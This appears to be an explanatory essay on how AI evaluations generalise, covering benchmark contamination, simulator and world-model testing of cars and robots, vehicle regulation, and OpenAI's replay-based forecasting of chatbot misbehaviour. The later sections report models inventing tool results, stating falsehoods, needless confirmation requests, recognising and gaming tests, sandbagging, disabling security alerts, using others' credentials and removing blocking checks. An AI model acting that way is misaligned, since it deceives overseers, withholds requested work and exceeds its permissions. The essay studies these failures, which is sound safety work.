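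In the terms of validity theory, contamination undermines the generalisation and faulty hidden tests undermine the conceptualisation. Faulty tests lower a model's score while remembered answers raise it, so nobody can correct a score of 80% without knowing the size of both errors. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes its own test results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch runs only the 484 tasks that it could get to work on its own computers. In February 2026 it substantially upgraded the software through which models read files and run code. Results from before and after the upgrade are hard to compare because they measure the model and that software together.

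Developers can also mislead buyers by choosing which results to publish. If a company privately tests 20 versions of a model and enters only the best on a public leaderboard, luck inflates its score, as it does for the vendor that offers the best of 200 alarms. A company can also run its model on many benchmarks and report only those on which it did well, a practice that Freiesleben and Zezulka also mention. Even a correctly reported score from a sound test can therefore mislead, so a buyer needs to know which other versions and benchmarks the company tried.

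The cleanest remedy is to write new tasks after the developers have finished the model, as Recht and colleagues did for images. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately, and cites its own GDPval benchmark, in which trained reviewers grade the work, but admits that this takes a lot of resources. The tasks also have to stay private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check them for the kind of faults that the audit found. In the meantime, OpenAI recommended another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It reportedly withdrew that recommendation in July 2026.

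## Testing vehicles and robots in simulators

New test cases are enough for a model that answers one question at a time. A self-driving car is harder to test because whenever it brakes or steers, it changes what its cameras see next, and a recorded scene can't change to match. Developers therefore have to let the car drive, either on a road or in a simulator, a program that computes what the sensors would pick up and how the car would move. NAFEMS, an association of engineers who work with simulation, argues that regulators will need virtual testing because tests of autonomous vehicles must include situations that are too rare to meet in normal driving and too dangerous to recreate.

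### How a simulated test campaign works

Suppose a carmaker wants to know how often its driving model would hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. A simulated campaign goes as follows:

1. Describe the scenario. Engineers specify the road, the van and the pedestrian, and list what can vary, such as the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, the light and the grip of the road.
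2. Sample the parameters. For each run, a program draws a value for everything on the list. It has to keep related values together, since rain makes a road both darker and more slippery.
3. Run the model in the loop. The simulator produces a camera image, the driving model responds by steering or braking, and the simulator moves everything forward by a fraction of a second and produces the next image.
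4. Count failures by a rule fixed in advance, for instance any contact with the pedestrian.
5. Weight each failure by how often its scenario occurs on real roads.

The last step is necessary because testers deliberately simulate far more danger than drivers meet.

### Weighting a rare hazard

Suppose that real cars meet this hazard once in a million trips. If the testers simulated ordinary trips, nearly all the computing time would go on uneventful driving, so they put the hazard into one run in a hundred. It is then 10,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, and each failure should count for only 1/10,000 of a failure. This is importance weighting. The weight of a run with conditions x is

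w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of those conditions on a real trip and q(x) is their probability in a simulated one. Over n runs, the estimate is

failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The testers simulate 10,000 trips. About 100 of these contain the hazard, and in 30 of them the car hits the pedestrian. The estimated failure rate is 30 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or 3 in 10 million trips. Real cars would need about 100 million trips to produce 30 such collisions. With 30 failures, the 95% interval from sampling error alone is roughly 2 to 4 in 10 million.

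But the estimate is the product of two numbers, and only the car's 30% failure rate in encounters with the hazard comes from the simulator. The other number, one encounter per million trips, has to come from real driving. If the hazard is really five times as common, each failure should have carried a weight of 1/2,000, and the true failure rate is 15 in 10 million trips, five times the estimate. More simulated runs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every failure would carry the same wrong weight.

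Such mistakes are likely because rare hazards leave few records. If the carmaker's figure comes from five encounters in five million logged trips, the 95% interval for the hazard's frequency is about 0.3 to 2.3 per million trips. If the car fails in 30% of encounters, that gives a failure rate of about 1 to 7 per 10 million trips. The 30% can also be wrong. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones and the car would really fail in 60% of encounters, the failure rate is twice as high at any given hazard frequency, so the two errors multiply.

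The estimate also covers only the hazard that the testers had in mind. The other 9,900 runs were ordinary trips, each with a weight of about 1. Even if none of them ended in a failure, the failure rate on ordinary trips could still be up to 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, a thousand times the rate for the hazard. A carmaker that advertised "3 in 10 million" as the car's overall failure rate would be claiming far more than the campaign showed. If the testers didn't think to describe some other hazard, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, q(x) is zero for it and the sum leaves it out.

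### How engineers check a simulator

Using simulated failures to judge how a car will perform in use requires the further claim that the car would also have failed on a real road in the same conditions. This claim depends on simulator fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation reproduces the relevant features of the real environment. Engineers usually check fidelity in three stages.

Engineers first check the simulator's code for errors. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at a steady 5 metres per second squared should stop after 40 metres, so a simulator that gives 43 has a bug or uses time steps that are too long. They then calibrate the simulator by adjusting friction, mass, the colours of the camera image and similar settings until its output matches measurements. Finally, they run the same AI model from the same starting position in the simulator and in reality, and compare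 the outcomes. As in any held-out test, these paired runs must be separate from the measurements used for calibration.

Most published comparisons of this kind use robot arms, because a failed grasp costs little and a team can repeat it many times. Roboticists call the model that chooses a robot's actions a policy. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) compares policies using two measures that later studies have adopted. One is Pearson's correlation r between the policies' success rates in simulation and in reality, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The other, mean maximum rank violation or MMRV, measures errors of ranking. For each pair of policies i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ,

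violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts the two in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real attempts, and in 90%, 55% and 65% of simulated ones. The simulator swaps the second and third, which differ by 10 points in reality. The largest violations are therefore 0, 0.10 and 0.10, which gives an MMRV of about 0.07. For the same data, r is about 0.82. MMRV would be much lower if the two swapped policies were almost equally good in reality.

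Neither measure detects a constant error. A simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would still have perfect scores, with a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0. As with the ImageNet scores, anyone who relies on the success rate itself, and not just on the ranking, also needs to know the average gap between simulated and real success rates.

### The same policies in simulation and in reality

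The 2024 study found strong correlations between simulated and real performance for most policies. In one group of tasks, the simulator ranked every policy correctly on all but one. However, some policies were much more sensitive than others to differences between simulated and real images. A simulator's error therefore depends partly on the policy under test, and a simulator that accurately predicted how five earlier policies would perform may be wrong about a sixth.

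*SO-101 Bench* (2026) pairs simulated episodes with real ones, so it shows whether individual outcomes match, as well as overall success rates. Every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Depending on the policy, the simulated and real outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of pairs. The low end is poor, since two independent coin tosses would agree half the time, but some disagreement is unavoidable because a real robot doesn't repeat its own attempts exactly. That variation doesn't readily explain why the robot succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs and only in reality in 10. If disagreements were equally likely in either direction, the probability of such a lopsided split would be far below one in a million.

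Much of the gap came from ordinary differences between the simulated and real objects. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. Nothing in the simulated results showed that the bin's weight mattered. The team had also shrunk many of the larger objects in the simulator to between 70% and 90% of their real size.

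*SO-101 Bench* concludes that comparisons between policies carry over to reality and that simulated success rates should be read as an upper limit on real ones. The second conclusion is sound for its own simulator but doesn't hold in general. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 across general manipulation tasks, but it fell to 0.74 when the team included tasks that need precision. *X2Real* still judges its simulator adequate, citing a correlation of 0.84 for a score that gives credit for partial progress. The simulator may be adequate for identifying which tasks are hard for a policy, but its failure to predict the real success with the glasses should matter more to a buyer who needs a robot for precise work.

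Similar success rates in simulation and reality can hide differences in how a robot performs a task. The same policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but only the real robot picked up and placed the spoon smoothly on its first try. This difference may not matter if only the final outcome counts, but it does if the testers want to learn how close the robot came to dropping something.

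How realistic a simulator has to be, and in what respect, depends on the task. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a simulator that reconstructs a scene from images and also models soft objects. The team switched off physics tuning and colour matching one at a time to see what each contributed. For pushing a T-shaped block, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 without physics tuning but only 0.53 without colour matching. Physics tuning mattered more for packing soft toys, where the correlation was 0.69 without it and 0.81 without colour matching. IsaacLab, a standard simulator, had a correlation of 0.24 on a rope-routing task. Calling a simulator "validated" therefore means little without naming the task, and a team could spend months improving the images when the main source of error is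 friction.

A team that didn't trust the soft-body simulator's success rates could still have used it to decide when to stop training. One policy's success at packing toys peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and had dropped a long way by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality.

### Simulators that developers also train

In a conventional simulator, motion follows from equations that somebody wrote down. Since 2025 or so, many teams have been replacing those equations with a neural network trained on recordings of robots, usually called a world model. Given the current camera image and the robot's next action, the network predicts the next image. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets out how testers use one. At each moment t the policy π chooses an action

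aₜ = π(oₜ, sₜ, l),

where oₜ is what the robot sees, sₜ is the position of its joints and l is the instruction. The world model predicts oₜ₊₁, the policy acts on this predicted image, and so on until the end of the task. Nobody has to measure the weight of a bin, because the network is supposed to have learned from the recordings how bins behave.

Simulation can greatly reduce the work of testing. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated the RoboArena robot competition for eight policies using about 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, and its ranking came close to the real one. The correlation improved with more trials. The highest agreement comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compares six policies over 90 matched sessions each. The correlation with reality was 0.983 and MMRV was 0.002, so any policies the simulator ranked in the wrong order performed almost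 equally well in reality.

Still, this correlation is uncertain because it is based on only six policies. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1. The test was also easier than the loop that *GigaWorld-1* describes, because the world model received each policy's whole sequence of actions along with the first image. The policies couldn't react to the simulated images, so a small error in one image couldn't lead to a wrong action and then a bigger error in the next image. Other studies made the comparison easy in other ways. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, for four kinds of policy on four tasks, but took its starting positions from the range on which the simulator had been trained. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used only five real attempts for each policy and task. A policy that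 succeeds in three attempts out of five could have a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

World models also make mistakes that a conventional simulator wouldn't. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that when a robot's grasp failed, existing world models often showed it completing the task anyway. Its own model, trained further to make the images follow the actions, reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. One likely cause of these false successes is that people mostly record robots doing tasks correctly, so the networks have seen few failures. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, both world models tested made the tasks easier than they really were.

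Underestimates are just as much of a problem for someone choosing a policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models on eight policies. One, a general video model adapted to the robot's tasks, underestimated the three best policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Their reference success rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, so it would have scored them at about 67%, 69% and 67%, with the best policy marginally behind the other two. Its correlation was still 0.91. PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight correctly, with an average gap of 2.8 points.

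But those reference success rates came from LIBERO, a conventional simulator, not from a real robot. The labels in *DreamTrue* also came from a simulator. Being within 2.8 points of LIBERO is useful to someone who already has reason to trust LIBERO on these tasks. If LIBERO overestimated success rates by 20 points, a learned copy would overestimate them by about 20 points too.

This leads to a regress, because developers build a world model by trial and error, just as they build the policy it tests, so all the doubts about the policy also apply to the simulator. Its developers may have tried many versions and reported the one that agreed best with a handful of policies, and its recordings may not resemble the place where the robot will work. Often a third learned model scores the results. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, GPT-5 classified the generated videos by whether the robot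 had succeeded, and *RoboWorld* used GPT-4o in the same way.

Paired runs on a real robot stop the regress without requiring anyone to understand the networks. When the predicted success rates match the real ones, the world model and the judge have together worked well enough, at least for those policies and tasks. It is uncertain how far the match extends beyond them, which makes three uses riskier than they look.

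Testers want simulators mostly for new policies, which may behave in ways that no earlier policy did and so lead to scenes where nobody has checked the simulator's accuracy. Teams also use the same world model to train policies and to evaluate them. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes both uses. If a world model wrongly shows loose grasps succeeding, a policy trained in it may learn to grasp loosely, and would then get excellent results when tested in the same world model.

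The third use is testing rare and dangerous events, which is what makes simulation attractive. A team can pair thousands of ordinary simulated and real runs but hardly any collisions, so it validates the simulator on common situations and then uses it for uncommon ones. This is partly justified for a simulator based on equations, because the laws of motion are the same in a skid as in a gentle stop. Once engineers have measured the tyres' grip, they have reason to expect the simulated skid to be roughly right. A world model has only its recordings, and few of those will contain a skid. For the pedestrian behind the van, I would want a conventional simulator for the braking, whatever produced the images.

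### What regulators ask for

Carmakers already use simulated results to get vehicles approved, so regulators have had to decide when to trust those results. The most important rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. Both require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026).

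The rules combine virtual tests, track tests and real driving, and manufacturers have to present the results in a safety case. A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires them to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* gives more detail about the draft, though rFpro sells simulation software and has an interest in the subject. By its account, manufacturers must also:

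- state the toolchain's assumptions and sources of uncertainty
- estimate its numerical errors
- explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results.

These demands suit the robot experiments well. A team that had to explain why its robot binned all nine objects in simulation but only three of nine in reality would soon have checked the bin's weight. The demands work less well for rare hazards, where there may be no real result to compare with the simulated one. The rules also set no single pass mark for the vehicle's performance, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley. Much therefore depends on the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case.

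In November 2026, neither set of rules bound carmakers by itself. One is UN Regulation No. 185, drafted under a 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's members of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. Members accept each other's vehicle approvals, so a simulator that one country's authority finds credible could help put cars on the roads of many others.

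The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Its members established it on 24 June 2026, but each still has to bring it into national law. A country that can't do so has to give written notice of the reason, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Guidance on applying both sets of rules was due before the World Forum in November 2026, with a vote possible in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). An earlier draft of the guidance covered ways of assessing a simulator's credibility but added no new obligations.

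The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, ahead of the World Forum. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains.

An authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal for the UN guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would allow these tests to be virtual as long as they stay within what the toolchain can do. Repeating a manufacturer's scenarios in the manufacturer's own simulator would catch misreported results. But if the simulated tyres grip too well, the authority would get the same wrong result, and it would need a different simulator or a test track to catch the error.

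## Forecasting a language model's behaviour from replayed conversations

Developers can find out how a new chatbot model would have answered last month's users by giving it last month's conversations and reading its replies. They already have most of what they need for this test, because the situations a chatbot has to handle are texts that users have typed. To test a driving model in a simulator, by contrast, engineers have to build the road, the weather and the pedestrians.

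OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents Deployment Simulation, a forecasting method of this kind, as a complement to the company's other safety tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that developers usually write or pick test prompts because they are difficult or dangerous. These prompts show how a model behaves under pressure, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. They can also miss situations that nobody thought of, and models often recognise them as tests.

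### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. The method has five steps:

1. Sample past conversations. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. Let X write the next reply.
3. Audit the replies. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
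4. Freeze the measurements. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions by which another language model will grade each kind, and counts how many replies the grader flags. If it flags 50 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. Check the forecast after release, by running the same graders on real conversations with X.

The method forecasts r(X), the rate of some behaviour once people use model X. Its forecast is r(X → Y), the rate of the same behaviour when X continues conversations that began with model Y.

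A random sample of real conversations contains each kind of situation about as often as users produce it, so evaluators don't have to estimate an operational profile and weight the results. Unlike most safety scores, the forecast also predicts a particular rate, so the model's behaviour after release can show that the forecast was wrong.

The fifth step, however, shows only whether OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag, not whether they flag the right things. If a grader misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast can still look accurate. Judging whether a grader is right about deception often depends on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal what the model is doing.

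The method also stops after one reply, so it won't show whether X's manner leads users to ask for different things. However, Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, API use and any conversation with an attached file. A hospital that built its own service on GPT-5.4 would therefore learn little from the forecast about its patients' conversations, though it could replay those itself.

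### Predicting the direction of change

The team forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern the model's own conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done. The team analysed the three earlier models retrospectively, when the outcomes of their releases were already available.

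The simplest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts, which are real user messages that had previously led models to misbehave. In the nine categories that have such a test, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the releases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

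The replay has a clear lead, but two details weaken it somewhat. Three of the six wrong forecasts from the difficult prompts concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could only predict no change. Without those three cases, the replay is right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team finalised its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The replay got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two.

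### Predicting the rate

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the team preregistered its hypotheses, publicly recording them and how it would score them. The results did not support the main hypothesis, which was that the replay would forecast rates better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

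| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
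| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. The grader had flagged only three or four replies in roughly 200,000 replayed conversations from GPT-5.2, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000. Chance can't explain the miss, because the real rate would have produced about 70 flagged replies. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

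To score the forecasts, they used a rule that penalises surprise. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

The penalty is large when p is tiny and the behaviour turns out to be fairly common. The replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Its penalty was much lower for invented tool results and much higher for false statements. These two differences nearly cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap between the averages. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the replay would occur about two times in three.

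Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better where rates changed. It beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate moved by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison favours the replay, because assuming no change is bound to do badly in those categories. Developers can't know before a release which categories will change this much, so they can't choose to use the replay for those and last year's rates for the rest.

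Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The correlation mainly shows that the method can distinguish common behaviours from rare ones, which a developer could largely do from the previous model's record.

The team also hypothesised that forecasts from the replay would predict rates better than estimates from the difficult prompts. They did so in six of nine categories, and an average advantage this large had a 4.7% probability of arising by chance. The team does not call this confirmation, because it corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. It had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team looked at the results. For the forecasts it made before the release, the corresponding probability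 was 13%. The team discloses all of this, along with another correction that made its method look worse.

### How the error divides

A forecast can fail because people's conversations with the new model differ from those they had with the old one, or because the simulated environment differs from the real ChatGPT. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could separate the two by having it continue its own users' conversations as well as GPT-5.2's:

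r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. In the first bracket, the model and the environment stay the same and only the conversations change. In the second, the model and the kind of conversation stay the same, so any difference comes from the environment. The two errors can cancel, so if the environment halved the rate and the set of conversations doubled it, the forecast would equal the real rate.

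The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it. Robot researchers face the same problem of simulator fidelity, but with friction and weight rather than software settings.

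Developers can check for some of this error before a release by replaying conversations with the old model, because they already know how often it misbehaves in real use. In the replay, GPT-5.2 produced harassment 37.6 times per 100,000, against 56.0 in real use. Scaling the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, so the replay environment's effect on one model only roughly predicts its effect on the next.

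The choice of conversations had a smaller effect. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions in the meantime. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations, and warns that people could use a much more capable model in ways that old conversations don't help predict.

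### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the model only has to write text. An agent, a model that carries out a task by taking many actions, may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times, and it is often impossible to reconstruct everything it would have found. Running an unreleased model on the live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

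The team's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools. The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's programming agent. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

To test how realistic the simulation was, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. When the simulation ran without the extra help, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all the extra help, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The team had spent eight rounds improving both the simulation and the judge's instructions. The result shows only that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the two apart, and a later model might be able to.

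### New and rare failures

The third step, the audit, looks for behaviour that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the team showed afterwards that the audit would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew there was something to find when it ran the audit.

For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and its audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. A misbehaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion depends on the audit never missing a behaviour that appears ten times or more, and one successful detection is weak evidence for that.

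Replaying conversations is unlikely to reveal much rarer failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method could deliberately sample riskier conversations and then correct the estimates for the oversampling, much as testers of self-driving cars weight simulated hazards. That would not help with a danger that arises only from something the old model couldn't do.

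### Replaying public conversations

Only a developer has its users' conversations. To see whether outsiders could still use the method, the team tried it on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without names.

Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, against 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. With the reasoning hidden from the grader, the average error for the misconduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

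Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. The public data reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the people in the old chats had never used a model that did this. But the forecasts were imprecise, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six categories related to agents' work as for the rest. These larger errors are unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

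Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging whether each reply contained anything wrong. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing high-stakes test scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether everyday chats reveal something general about a model's safety or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge ranked the models in almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

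### When a model recognises the test

Replay is also meant to address evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An X-ray model does the same computation in a test as in a clinic, but a language model can produce reasoning about whether a request looks like a test, and its next action can depend on the conclusion. If its actions do depend on this, a test score may describe only how the model behaves in tests.

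Models are good at telling tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports an experiment in which nine models sorted 1,000 transcripts into the two categories. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. All nine mistook too many real conversations for tests. Training can also increase evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an OpenAI training run in which its rate rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (June 2026) reported that Chinese models had started close to zero and nearly caught up with American ones in a few months.

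Williams and colleagues measured how much replay reduces the problem for GPT-5.2. They recorded how often a separate copy of the model classified a transcript as a test. They also counted instances of "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the work.

| Source of the transcripts | Called a test | Contains metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
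| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench programming tasks | 100% | 29% |

A model could recognise the ordinary tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations lack these signs because real people wrote them. But the figures in the table are for chats, which require little simulation. In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that replay has the same weakness as other tests when it is used to test agents, since one inconsistent response from a simulated tool can reveal that the environment is artificial.

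### Models that did worse in the test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. They compared the agents' behaviour in a safety test with comparable decisions in real use. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

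Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, depending on the model. It also reports that the models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real-use cases, which came from anonymised Codex sessions.

How often the models respected the warning depended on the purpose they attributed to the test. The overall rate was 46.1% of attempts. It was 61.3% when their reasoning correctly identified the test as one about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when their reasoning wrongly identified it as a test of resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material. A model that mistakes the warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

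These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour. Some tasks may have contained odder warnings, which were easier both to misread and to ignore. Hsu and Arnesen tested this by changing what they told the models. Telling them that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the right purpose and telling them the wrong one both changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

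Anyone relying on this test would have been too pessimistic about all six models. But a test whose purpose is obvious could push scores up instead, so scores from such tests aren't a safe lower limit on how well models do in real use. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen caution that their matching of test cases with real ones is approximate and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. By OpenAI's account, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the ranking held up better than the scores, as it did for ImageNet.

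An experiment from outside the companies seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a programming task that invites cheating. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark for agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two results may be compatible, because the added line mentions behaviour and so gives a clue to the test's purpose as well as identifying it as a test.

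In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers realise, and admits that its ways of measuring this are imperfect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report also discusses "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities. A model might do this because someone instructed it to, or to improve its chances of release. If a model did this, its low score would be poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

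Anthropic has responded partly by building scenarios from real internal transcripts and adding realistic infrastructure. This realism can be risky, since some test environments in 2026 turned out not to be isolated from real systems.

### Fixed tests, observation and audits

In the same December account, OpenAI sorts its evidence about alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) into three kinds and describes what each misses.

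Fixed tests give every model the same tasks, so they are good for comparing models and noticing when an old fault returns. But they cover only failures that somebody has already thought of. An unchanged test can also lose its value, because newer models may be able to distinguish its environment from real use when older models could not.

Watching models during training and in daily work reveals behaviour that nobody planned to test. One agent at OpenAI switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the office chat service, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. But monitors can miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and users and tasks change from one model to the next. When a safeguard blocks an action, observers also can't see what the model would have done afterwards. Much of the observation happens inside OpenAI,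 where researchers do different work from most customers.

In an adversarial audit, AI agents with plenty of computing power search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such an audit can show that a failure is possible, but one that finds nothing may have been too short. Audits also don't show how often a failure occurs in real use, and their findings depend on the auditors' access and resources, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes.

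The three kinds of evidence can make up for some of each other's gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that had been through the company's existing tests but failed in new ways when a limited group of staff used it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added closer monitoring before restoring it. This approach works only if the early failures are mild enough to learn from.

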